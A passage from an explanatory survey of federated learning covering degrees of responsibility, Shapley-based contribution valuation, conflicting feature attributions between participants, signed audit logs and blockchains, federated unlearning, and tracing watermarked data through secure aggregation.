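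*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a degree of responsibility that handles such cases. A party's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make its action decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. In the X-ray example, two other hospitals would have to correct their labels before a given hospital's labels became decisive, so each of the four has a responsibility of 1/3.

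Blame also depends on what a party knew or should have known. One of Chockler and Halpern's examples is a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Only the person with that rifle caused the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In another example, a doctor's treatment kills a patient because of a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The doctor is fully responsible in Chockler and Halpern's sense but perhaps not to blame.

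The same could be true of a hospital that bought labelling software with a hidden fault. Investigators might trace a prediction to the hospital's records, but they would still have to find out whether staff had ignored warnings. Even that wouldn't settle the moral question, which Chockler and Halpern say also depends on the party's intentions and what else it could have done.

TraceFL and ProToken also always divide 100% of the responsibility for a prediction among the participants. An error might come from the server operator's choice of settings or from something the model learned before the federation started, but neither can appear in the ranking.

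### What is a participant worth overall?

Federations also want to know how much each participant has contributed overall, often to share out rewards. A hospital can be valuable overall and still cause a particular error, for example if it supplies most of the good scans but mislabels one rare tumour.

The usual answer is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average improvement a participant brings when the participants join one by one, taken over every possible order. Suppose the shared model is 70% accurate before a round. Adding only hospital A's update would raise accuracy to 78%, adding only B's to 74%, and adding both to 80%. A adds 8 points if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is 7. B adds 4 or 2, so its value is 3, and the two values sum to the full 10-point gain.

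Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, apply this round by round and add up the results. For a participant $i$ in round $t$, the value is

$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{|I_t|} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)}{\binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}}$$

where $I_t$ is the set of participants in the round and $v_t(S)$ is the performance of the model after adding only the updates from group $S$. Within a round, the values add up to the total improvement, participants with the same effect get the same value, and a participant whose update never changes the performance gets nothing. No other formula has these properties and also lets the values for different tasks be added together.

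The server can reuse the updates it already has, so nobody needs to train again. But it has to test a model for every possible group, which means 1,024 models for 10 participants and over a million for 20. According to *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026), exact calculation is intractable beyond about 20 participants, so researchers usually test a sample of the groups or orders.

In principle, $v_t$ could be the model's confidence that one particular X-ray is clear, and the Shapley value would then describe that prediction. In practice, $v_t$ is usually the model's performance on test data that the server holds. If those data include few children, a children's hospital may get a low value however good its records are. Participants also get a value of zero for rounds in which the server didn't select them, so two hospitals with identical data can end up with different totals. *Improving Fairness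 for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) also concludes that using these values directly can be unfair.

Approximate Shapley values can be unreliable as well. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, gave five participants similar images but replaced between none and all of their labels at random. They compared a common Shapley approximation with a simpler score based on how closely each participant's weights matched the direction of the average:

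| Labels replaced at random | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley approximation | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| Similarity to the average | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

The Shapley approximation gave the highest score to the participant with 75% random labels. The differences between scores were no larger than the variation between runs, so the scores were almost useless for judging data quality. The problem may lie in the approximation, which skips many comparisons to save time, rather than in Shapley values themselves. The similarity score ranked the participants correctly, but not when the server used a different method to combine updates. In another test, it mostly reflected how much data each participant had. Pejo and colleagues also showed that participants can manipulate such scores.

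A single score may not be enough, even if it is accurate. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, February 2026) scored participants separately for their effects on accuracy, fairness between groups, tolerance of random noise and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. With 20 participants, the accuracy scores were almost uncorrelated with the other three, with every correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. But the scores for noise tolerance and resistance to misleading inputs were related to each other, with correlations above 0.5.

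Pejo used the same Shapley approximation that failed to detect random labels, and scores that are mostly noise would be uncorrelated. However, the strong link between the two kinds of robustness suggests that the scores contain some real information. When Pejo scored the 20 participants by leaving out one at a time, some correlations with accuracy were clearly negative, reaching −0.55 for resistance to misleading inputs in an image task. In that task, participants who contributed more to accuracy tended to contribute less to resistance, so paying them only for accuracy would have rewarded the wrong ones if the federation also cared about security.

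## Can a federated model explain its decisions?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant wants to know what in their application counted against them, and probably doesn't care whose training data shaped the model. To explain the refusal, a federation can analyse the finished model or train one that people can read directly.

### Splitting a score among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, such as income and late payments. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies the Shapley values from the previous section to features instead of participants. The software starts from a reference case, such as the bank's average customer, and swaps in the applicant's values one feature at a time to see how each changes the score.

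Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves all the inputs gradually from the reference case $r$ to the real case $x$ and adds up each input's effect along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \tau(x-r)\big)\, d\tau$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $\phi_i$ the attribution for input $i$.

With either method, the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and that of the reference case. They therefore depend on the reference case, which usually comes from the training data. In a federation, each participant has only its own part of that data, and *GLOR-FLEX* points out that the server has none.

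### One applicant, two explanations

Suppose two banks share a model that gives one point for every $1,000 of income and takes away 10 for every late payment. Both approve anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant earns $50,000 and has made two late payments, so the score is 50 − 20 = 30 and both banks refuse. Each bank then explains the score by comparing the applicant with its own average customer:

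| | Average income | Average late payments | Average score | Attribution: income | Attribution: late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | $40,000 | 3 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Second bank | $70,000 | 1 | 60 | −20 | −10 |

The two banks would give the applicant opposite explanations without either making a mistake. The first would say that the applicant's income and payment record both counted in their favour, even though it refused the loan, while the second would say that both counted against them.

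If the banks are the same size, they could use secure aggregation to find their joint averages of $55,000 in income and two late payments. Both would then report −5 for income and 0 for late payments. The explanations would agree, but the applicant still wouldn't learn from them that one fewer late payment would have been enough.

Bogdanova, Imakura and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Transparency in Distributed Machine Learning with Explainable Data Collaboration*, produced the same kind of contradiction with US census records. They gave one participant 90% of the high earners, trained a joint model to predict income and had each participant explain its predictions with SHAP. For one person, marital status counted towards a high income in one participant's explanation and equally strongly against it in the other's. The researchers set up this worst case and picked it by hand.

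They then gave both participants the same reference, the median of a shared set of randomly generated records. In a broader test on five datasets, the typical difference between the participants' attributions fell by 43% to 86%. Some disagreement remained because their system, which is related to federated learning, gives each participant a slightly different model. The median of randomly generated records may also be an odd reference point for a real applicant.

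A server with its own test data can use it to explain the model's decisions. *XAI FL-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, computes SHAP values both at each participant and on a test set at the server. Such a test set is harder to assemble for hospitals, which usually join a federation because they can't share representative patient records.

Researchers know little about how much federated training itself changes explanations. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies and found only one that measured this effect. In that study, which predicted taxi journey times, the participants' own models ranked the inputs differently, but their combined attributions agreed with those of a centrally trained model.

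### What an explanation can reveal

In the loan example, the applicant may be able to use the explanation to work out the average income of the first bank's customers. If they earn $50,000 and know that each $1,000 is worth a point, they can infer from an attribution of +10 that the average is $40,000. Someone else who saw the explanation and knew that average could work out the applicant's income in the same way. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) is about this second kind of attack, which infers private inputs from an explanation.

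In a vertical federation, an explanation can reveal one organisation's information to another. Suppose a bank and a retailer jointly predict whether a customer will repay a loan. If the bank sees an attribution of −15 for "late-night purchases", it learns something about the customer's habits that the retailer did not mean to share. *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values* (2019) therefore treats all the other company's inputs as a single feature. The bank would see separate figures for income and late payments, and one combined figure for all the retailer's inputs.

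Bogdanova and colleagues tested this approach by splitting twelve census features equally between two parties. For 100 people, the partial explanations looked consistent with the full ones. But the bank can still learn from the combined figure whether the customer's shopping record helped or hurt, and the customer can't find out which part of the record mattered. They also describe a version that gives the full explanation to the customer, who can often see both companies' records about them anyway.

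### Making participants' explanations agree

*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* introduces xFedAlign, which coordinates explanations during training:

1. Each participant trains the shared model as usual. It also trains a surrogate, a small model that imitates the shared model's answers on the participant's own data.
2. The participant applies integrated gradients to the surrogate, rescales each explanation so that its weights add up to 1, and averages the explanations for each class, such as each digit from 0 to 9.
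3. It keeps only the largest weights (128 of 784 pixels for digit images), clips and rounds them, adds noise and sends them to the server. For all ten digits this takes about 3 KB per round.
4. The server takes the median of each weight across participants and sends the result back as a common reference.
5. The participants adjust their surrogates to bring their explanations closer to this reference.

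The noise gives participants only a weak privacy guarantee. Differential privacy has to cover the worst case, which here is a summary with its whole weight of 1 on a single pixel. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives ε ≈ 98 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one class in one round. The paper also relies on secure aggregation, but a server can't calculate a median from a sum. It would need the individual summaries or a more elaborate protocol.

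The researchers measured disagreement as explanation drift, the average distance between each participant's explanation and a common one:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathrm{JSD}\big(E_i^{(c)}\,\|\,R^{(c)}\big)$$

Here $E_i^{(c)}$ is participant $i$'s explanation for class $c$, $R^{(c)}$ is the common explanation for that class, $K$ is the number of participants and $C$ is the number of classes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical explanations and at most about 0.69. The table gives results for eight participants with very different data.

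| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, xFedAlign | Drift, separate explanations | Drift, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.0% | 93.0% | 0.110 | 0.076 |
| Small photographs | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| News articles | 70.7% | 71.0% | 0.263 | 0.166 |
| Film reviews | 55.0% | 70.2% | 0.129 | 0.043 |
| Census income | 79.7% | 79.9% | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| German credit | 31.5% | 72.5% | 0.072 | 0.012 |

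Alignment doesn't reduce accuracy because it changes only the surrogates, not the shared model. For the same reason, it can't have caused the large gains on film reviews and credit. The ordinary credit model had failed, since reversing all its yes-or-no answers would have made it right 68.5% of the time.

The drop in drift is also hard to interpret. The researchers compared each method's explanations with that method's own common explanation, so the two columns measure drift from different references. They credit the drop mainly to alignment, but their tests on digits suggest that the noise matters more. Drift rose from 0.084 to 0.093 without alignment and to 0.133 without the noise. On the scale the paper gives, the noise is more than ten times the average weight, so it may be lowering drift just by blurring the reference.

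Agreement is useful only if the explanations are also correct. One test removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On the unevenly divided digits, average confidence as pixels were removed was 0.17 with xFedAlign and 0.34 with separate explanations, so xFedAlign was better at finding the pixels that mattered. On news articles the difference was small, and a reverse test that adds inputs back slightly favoured the separate explanations.

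The paper warns that aligned explanations guarantee neither fairness nor "causal faithfulness". In one of its examples, the separate explanation for a person in the census data gave considerable weight to sex, while xFedAlign ranked sex near the bottom. The researchers regard this as an improvement because it fits what experts know about income. But an explanation should describe what the model used, not what it ought to have used. If the model did rely on sex, the aligned explanation would help hide discrimination, and every participant would give the same misleading explanation.

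### Models that people can read

Decision trees and lists of rules avoid this problem because the model itself is the explanation. However, a server can't average two trees the way it averages two networks, since the trees may apply different tests in a different order. *An interpretable client decision tree aggregation process for federated learning* (Argente-Garrido, 2025) instead merges participants' trees into a single tree.

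Fuzzy systems use rules such as "if temperature is high and blood pressure is low, then sepsis", where a temperature can be partly high and partly normal. In *Trustworthy AI in Heterogeneous Settings*, each participant turns every training record into a rule, removes duplicates and sends the list to the server. Suppose 8 of the 10 patients who fit the conditions at one hospital had sepsis, but only 1 of 5 at another. Ignoring partial matches, the merged rule for sepsis gets a weight of (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.6. The rule that predicts no sepsis from the same conditions gets 0.4, so the server discards it. The second hospital now has a rule that is wrong for 4 of the 5 patients it applies to, but its doctors can read the rule and see the problem.

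Such rules can also expose patients. A rule produced by only one record is a rounded copy of that record. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding differential privacy to federated trees.

In *An Approach to Federated Learning of Explainable Fuzzy Regression Models*, Corcuera Barcena, Ducange and colleagues (2022) found that their merged fuzzy model predicted more accurately than the models participants trained alone. But Lopez-Ramos and colleagues report that one federated fuzzy system needed more rules on average than its centralised equivalent, which makes it harder to read.

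*Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data* (Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa, 2026) combines many short rules into one model. Hospitals first send noisy histograms of measurements such as age, which the server uses to choose common cut-off points. Each hospital then grows small trees with those cut-offs and turns their branches into rules, and the federation jointly fits a weight for each rule. In simulations with 1,000 records split between 2 and 20 participants, the federated model predicted about as well as the same kind of model trained on pooled data. Models that participants trained alone became steadily worse as the data were split among more participants.

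The researchers also applied the method to 371 trauma patients from three hospitals, and it produced 82 rules for predicting death. A 30-year-old who is nearly fully conscious (14 on a scale from 3 to 15) and has an injury score of 30 out of 75 meets the five most important rules. Four of these lower the odds of death by 16% to 20% each, and the fifth raises them by 21%. Together they multiply the odds by 0.80 × 1.21 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.84 ≈ 0.55. A doctor can check this by hand, but would also have to go through the 77 other rules. Two of the top five are nearly identical, with age limits of 56.64 and 57.23.

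Readable models lose more accuracy on some kinds of data than on others. The xFedAlign tests included a model whose final weights serve as the explanation. With evenly divided data, it was 83.0% accurate on census income, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary network. On small photographs, it was 28.2% accurate, compared with 56.3%. The tests came from researchers promoting a rival method, but the pattern is plausible because a person's income is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel. Readable models therefore seem realistic for loan applications and patient tables, but not for X-rays.

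### Is medical federated learning a double black box?

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, argue that federated learning adds a second kind of opacity to medicine. The first, inference opacity, is familiar from other neural networks. A model gives a patient a 73% chance of developing breast cancer, and her doctor can't tell her why. The second, federation opacity, means that nobody can inspect or correct the whole dataset behind the model. (Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use "double black box" for something narrower, predictions in vertical federations.)

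The second kind makes the first harder to cope with, because developers can't search the training data for the cause of an error. For example, one hospital might have a first-year resident label its scans while another has several experts agree on each label, and the developer can't see the difference. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that federated learning is incompatible with explaining a prediction by the training examples behind it. They accept that explanations can still draw on input features or the network's internal workings.

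Much of this opacity comes from choices that a federation could make differently. It can avoid inference opacity by using a rule-based model, if it can accept lower accuracy. The noisy histograms in Wan and colleagues' method provide information about the training data, which Hatherley and colleagues say studies of medical federated learning can't do. Tracing methods can sometimes identify the hospital behind a planted fault, at least in a federation that chooses not to use secure aggregation, although Hatherley and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to find out which hospital caused an error.

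The second black box is also already familiar to some people. A doctor who uses a commercial model trained on pooled data usually can't look at those data either. Federation mainly takes away developers' and auditors' ability to look at the training data.

As long as the records stay where they are, no single person in a federation can browse all of them. Statistics cover only what somebody thought to measure. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark on the scans of patients who already have a diagnosis, and the model learns to detect the mark instead of the tumour. No histogram of ages or diagnoses would reveal this. The hospital's staff could find the mark by looking through their scans, but the other members would have to rely on them to look and to report what they found.

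## What records and remedies make a federation accountable?

Members of a federation usually can't inspect one another's data, so they must rely on what each member reports. A signature on a report shows who made it and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true. If one member's data turns out to be bad, the others also need a way to remove that data's influence from the model.

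### Signed claims at every stage

In AF2, a system from IBM Research and the German institute fortiss, everyone involved in the training signs claims about what they did. Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, want these claims to be:

- verifiable, with evidence that lets others check each step;
- undeniable, because the author signs with a private key and can't disown the claim later;
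- auditable, so that an outsider can prove misbehaviour, if necessary by repeating the training;
- tamper-evident, so that any later change will very probably show.

Their example is a group of German cities that ask residents for ideas and want a model to sort the replies by topic. The texts may contain private information, and the cities have no legal basis for sharing them. Under AF2, they would train the model together like this:

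1. A project owner, such as a consultancy or a group representing all the cities, signs a specification. It sets out the type of model, how to prepare the texts and how the server should combine updates. The server and each city then sign the version they are actually using.
2. Each city signs a fingerprint (hash) of its texts and a note of where they came from. After preparing the texts, it signs a description of what it did.
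3. In each round, the server signs the model it sends to each city, and the city signs the model it received. After training, the city signs its update, its settings and the fingerprint of the data it used. The server signs a list of the updates it combined.
4. If anyone changes the finished model, for example to reduce bias, the server signs a description of that too.

Software compares the claims with rules set by the project owner. For example, it can check whether the server used the same update that a city signed. It records the results in a FactSheet, a summary for the auditor that marks each verified claim with a green tick and links to the evidence. The FactSheet also shows when the server's and a city's claims about an update don't match, though the auditor may still have to work out which of them is at fault.

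The prototype's sample log shows that one of the five participants had 703 training texts and that after two rounds the model sorted 43.7% of the test texts correctly. It also shows that in round 5 the server selected update number 4 using Krum, a rule designed to resist corrupted updates. An auditor could count how often Krum chose each city's update and notice if it never chose one from a city whose residents raise unusual issues. Lesaignoux and colleagues' filtering method, by contrast, hides such exclusions even from the participants.

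One of the sample entries names the aggregation rule where it should name the software that loads the data. This is probably a misprint in the paper, but if a city signed such an entry, AF2 would preserve the mistake.

### What the record should contain

AF2's claims end with the finished model and don't cover the decision to put it into use. If an X-ray model misses a tumour, an investigator would also need to know which version read the scan and who approved that version. A usable record would contain at least the following:

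| Entry | Who signs it | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Data: origin, size, preparation, known gaps, fingerprint | Each participant | That the records are genuine and correctly labelled |
| Consent: the permission that covers the data | Each participant | That the people concerned really agreed |
| Configuration: software, settings, privacy budget | Project owner, server and participants | That nobody ran other software as well |
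| Participation: who joined each round, and which updates the server used | Server and participants | That participants trained on the data they declared |
| Evaluations: results overall and for each group, and the test data used | Whoever ran the test | That future patients will resemble the test data |
| Approval: who released which version, and on what evidence | A named person | That this person read the evidence |

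In AF2, consent means that the participants agreed to the specification, not that patients agreed to the use of their scans. A hospital can state which permission covers its data, but an auditor would have to check the hospital's files to confirm it.

A fingerprint has similar limits. If a hospital invented 500 scans, their fingerprint would be as valid as any other. But a fingerprint makes an inspection more useful, because the hospital can't swap in better scans undetected before the auditor arrives.

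A fingerprint of the training data can reveal that scans were replaced only if it is computed from the scans themselves. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture*, designed a registry for hospitals that train a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The registry's "data version" is a hash of only the time and the size of the data, so a hospital could replace every scan with another of the same size and the entry would still match.

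### Signed log or blockchain?

Tampering with a log is easier to detect if each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Federated Chain*, explain how this works in a blockchain. If somebody changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and every later entry becomes invalid.

However, someone who holds the only copy could recalculate all the later fingerprints. They couldn't forge other people's signatures, but they could leave out entries they didn't like. A blockchain makes this harder by giving copies to many computers, which have to agree on each new entry. *Towards Blockchain-Driven, Secure and Transparent Audit Logs* (2018) argues that, in ordinary audit logs, copies held by several parties make tampering more complicated and expensive.

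Six hospitals that know each other could get much of this protection without a blockchain. Each could keep a copy of the signed log and compare its latest fingerprint with the others' after every round. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes another option, which is to connect the servers' secure hardware to a ledger that only accepts new entries, so that no server can return to an earlier state and hide the later rounds.

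A blockchain is more useful when strangers can join and nobody trusts anyone to keep the log. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) presents a design for this situation. Participants pay a deposit to join a round and publish the fingerprints of their updates. A coordinator averages the updates outside the blockchain and publishes the new model's fingerprint. The blockchain then handles refunds and rewards.

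With $N$ participants and $R$ rounds, the number of transactions is

$$2 + R(2N + 2) + N$$

because every participant makes two transactions per round and later claims its money. For 200 participants and 12 rounds, this comes to 5,026. The fingerprints took up only 0.163 MiB, compared with 144.9 MiB for the models and updates, and the finished model was exactly as accurate as without the blockchain. Balla and Lalis used a local test network, so their results don't show what delays or fees to expect on a public one. Phones would be a much harder case. Google's Japanese keyboard model, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, would need about 39 million transactions even before anyone claimed a reward.

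Keeping records on a blockchain seems to add little overhead in small federations. In Lo and colleagues' tests with three simulated hospitals, adding an entry took 2.3 seconds on average for one hospital, and at most 16.5 seconds when all three wrote in turn. The team had also tried to store whole models on the blockchain, but the models were too large. A simulation in *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) stored only fingerprints, identifiers and signatures, and its ledger was under 12 KB after 15 rounds.

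With AuditFL, an auditor can download the updates, repeat the averaging and compare the result with the published fingerprint. A coordinator who made up the average would leave public evidence. But a dishonest coordinator could leave out an update and claim that it could not be downloaded. The blockchain does not check the updates themselves, so it would accept this claim, and the participant that sent the update could lose its deposit. The audit also requires everyone's individual updates to stay available, which makes it easier to reconstruct the training data from them.

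### Keeping the logs at home

Detailed logs can reveal business secrets or private information. Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, propose that participants keep their logs and share only short, signed summaries. Their system, FAIR-O, builds on the FAIR principles for research data, which say that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The O stands for observability, which has three levels:

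- infrastructure, such as computing power, storage and network connections;
- data, including how recent and complete they are and whether their format has changed;
- trust, which covers compliance with data-use policies, the data's origin and audit events.

In the prototype, participant A can see that participant B's air-quality dataset meets all the FAIR criteria but lacks a source of operational measurements and an identifier for linking events. FAIR-O therefore gives the dataset lower infrastructure and trust levels. A learns this without seeing B's records or logs. Fixed rules produce the evidence, and a small language model can explain the results to B's staff.

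The prototype's signatures are weaker than those in AF2, where only the author has the private key. Each is an HMAC, a code calculated from the message and a secret key. Checking the code requires the same key, so anyone who can check a message could also have written it. A could be confident that a summary came from B but couldn't prove this to an auditor.

Ge and Koshizuka also trained a model on semiconductor manufacturing data from two participants. They degraded the second participant's data by raising the share of missing values to 14.1%, adding noise and changing 16 labels. A summary could easily report the missing values, but someone would have to know the correct labels to notice the other errors. The prototype shows that participants can exchange this evidence, but it doesn't show whether the evidence improves a model, because the FAIR-O scores don't yet affect who takes part in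 training or how much each update counts.

### What a single trust score hides

*FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) gives a whole federation a single score between 0 and 1. The software converts each measurement to this scale and averages related measurements. It then averages those results into six "pillars", and the pillars into the total score, with equal weights unless the user changes them.

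Researchers compared two ways of training a model to detect attacks on nine internet-connected devices. The second used differential privacy, included more participants in each round and balanced the training data. The accountability scores here were calculated backwards from the totals.

| Pillar | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.31 | 0.36 |
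| Fairness | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Explainability | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accountability | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Federation (how it selects participants and combines updates) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Total | 0.57 | 0.68 |

If the second set-up's privacy score fell from 0.71 to 0, its total would still be about 0.56, almost the same as the first set-up's. A federation could therefore make up for having no privacy protection by scoring well on everything else.

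The pillar scores also have problems. In another test, turning on differential privacy with ε = 20 helped raise the privacy score from 0.31 to 0.64, although that setting guarantees almost no privacy. The fairness score measures differences between participants and imbalances in the data, but not whether the model treats men and women alike. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues left out that measure because they saw no clear way to calculate it without revealing sensitive information, though FairFed's secure totals offer a way to do so. The accountability score depends mostly on whether the FactSheet contains the required entries, not whether they are true, and it leaves out audits.

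The method also assumes an honest server, so its score can't be evidence that the server is honest. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose how much weight each measurement gets in the score. It would be safer for a federation to publish the measurements separately and set a minimum for each one that matters.

### Removing a participant's influence

If the records show that one of the six hospitals mislabelled its scans, deleting those scans doesn't change the model already trained on them. Removing their influence from the model is called federated unlearning, and people may also request it under privacy laws.

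The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the hospital's data. This takes about as much computation as the original training and requires all the other hospitals to take part again. Google's English keyboard model took three weeks to train, so retraining it whenever one person asked would be impractical.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced a faster method called FedEraser, which reuses old updates:

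1. During the original training, the server stores every participant's update from every second round.
2. To remove a hospital, the server returns to the untrained starting model and applies the other hospitals' first stored updates.
3. It can't reuse the later updates unchanged, because the hospitals calculated them from a model that the removed hospital had helped to train. The remaining hospitals therefore train the rebuilt model briefly. The server takes the direction of each new update and the length of the old one.
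4. The server averages these corrected updates, applies them and moves on to the next stored round.

If $U_k$ is hospital $k$'s stored update and $\hat U_k$ its new one, the corrected update is

$$\tilde U_k = \lVert U_k \rVert \,\frac{\hat U_k}{\lVert \hat U_k \rVert}.$$

For a stored update of (3, 4), which has length 5, and a new update of (0, 2), the corrected update is (0, 5).

With half the rounds and half the training in each, this should take about a quarter as long as retraining. In a test with 20 participants and small photographs, it took 751 seconds, while retraining took 3,010. Reusing the old updates without correcting them took 0.13 seconds, but the model's accuracy was 40.8% instead of 56.2%. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) stores fewer rounds and reports being two to three times as fast as retraining.

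Other methods correct the finished model directly. In *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (2022), the departing participant reverses its training by changing the weights to increase the error on its own data. A limit on how far the weights can move keeps this from ruining the model. The remaining participants then train for a few more rounds to repair the damage. The federation doesn't have to store old updates, but it needs the departing participant's help, which it may not get from a hospital that has closed or an attacker it has expelled.

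### Has the influence really gone?

One test of whether data has been erased from a model is whether a membership inference attack still works. Liu and colleagues attacked the models trained on photographs and measured the attack's success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score fell from 0.951 for the original model to 0.629 after FedEraser, slightly below the score for a retrained model.

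Another test is to compare how accurate the corrected and retrained models are on the removed participant's data. FedCARE (2026) comes very close by this measure, at 78.52% compared with 78.63% for retraining. But a retrained model usually gets most of these records right anyway, because it has learned from similar ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, therefore looked separately at the records the original model had memorised most, meaning those it got right mainly because it had trained on them. They removed one of ten participants from a model that sorts photographs into 100 categories:

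| Method | Accuracy on all the removed photographs | Accuracy on the most memorised 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 81.4% | 23.2% |
| Reversed training | 78.9% | 51.5% |
| FedRecovery, which uses stored updates and noise | 83.2% | 60.7% |
| FedMemPrune, Wei and colleagues' method | 80.8% | 30.8% |

The overall accuracies are similar, but the first two alternatives to retraining kept much more of what the model had memorised. FedMemPrune did better by resetting the weights that the remaining participants' training hardly changes, then training again. This took about half as long as full retraining. The comparison may exaggerate the difference from retraining, because the researchers chose the most memorised photographs partly by finding ones that retrained models got wrong. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on overall accuracy alone. In a hospital, the most memorised records would probably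 belong to patients with unusual conditions, who may also be the easiest to identify.

Participants can't easily run these tests because they have no retrained model for comparison. In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) say that participants have no reliable way to verify removal. *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a partial solution in which participants mark some of their data before training, then compare the model's responses to that data before and after removal. PrivEraserVerify lets a departing participant run a similar check. But a dishonest server that discovered the marks could remove only their influence and leave the influence of the participant's other data.

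### The risk of keeping old updates

FedEraser needs each participant's individual updates, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. The server also has to keep these updates for as long as someone might ask for removal. During that time, an intruder or a dishonest employee could use them to reconstruct training data, including data from participants who never asked to leave. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes another method, FedRecover, that stores past updates. It uses them to estimate most of the remaining participants' new updates, which saves those participants work but doesn't reduce the risk of someone reconstructing their data.

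Removing data from a model can expose that data. *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) describes an attack in which an honest-but-curious server compares the model before and after removal. The server uses the difference to estimate the gradient of the removed data, from which it can reconstruct features or labels. Anyone who kept the old model could try something similar, though with less information. The federation would therefore need to ask its members to delete old copies, and it may have no way to check that they did.

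Strong differential privacy for whole participants limits each one's influence on the model from the start, so removing a participant later is less necessary. A federation of ten hospitals usually can't use it, but could instead limit the risk by deleting stored updates after a fixed period. To remove a hospital thoroughly after that, the federation would have to retrain the model, and the remaining hospitals would need to have kept their data and be willing to train again.

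## Do privacy, fairness and traceability conflict?

Deleting stored updates protects the people whose data produced them, but it destroys evidence that could help trace an error to its source. Some conflicts between privacy, fairness and traceability follow from the definitions of these goals, so no system can avoid them. Others come from the design of existing systems, and a different design can reduce them.

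### Tracing through secure aggregation

TraceFL and ProToken need each participant's update, which secure aggregation hides. *FedAttr*, a method from May 2026, works around this by requesting several different sums of updates in the same round.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan have the updates 5, 3, 4 and 6. To estimate Carla's update, the server asks for the sums of two groups that include her and two smaller groups that don't:

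| With Carla | Sum | Without Carla | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 12 | Ana, Ben | 8 |
| Carla, Ana, Dan | 15 | Ben, Dan | 9 |
| Average | 13.5 | Average | 8.5 |

The difference is 5, but Carla's true update is 4. The estimate is too high because Ana appears more often on the left and Ben more often on the right. The server picks the groups at random, so these errors cancel out on average.

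The method's purpose is to enforce licences. A publisher hides a watermark in its documents, such as a slight preference for certain words or some invented facts, and models trained on the documents pick it up. To find out which participants used the documents:

1. The server estimates each participant's update in every round and sends the estimates to the publisher.
2. The publisher adds each estimate to the shared model and measures how strongly the result shows the watermark.
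3. It subtracts the shared model's own score. Without this step, the watermark that the shared model picked up in earlier rounds makes innocent participants look guilty. Even with their exact updates, a direct test wrongly flagged at least 57% of them.
4. It adds up each participant's scores over $T$ rounds, divides by $\sqrt{T}$ and flags anyone above 4.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with ten participants. Watermarked documents made up 20% of the training data for three of them. Within five rounds, the method identified all three and none of the other seven, with two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates. It added 32 minutes to 8.5 hours of training, or 6.3%.

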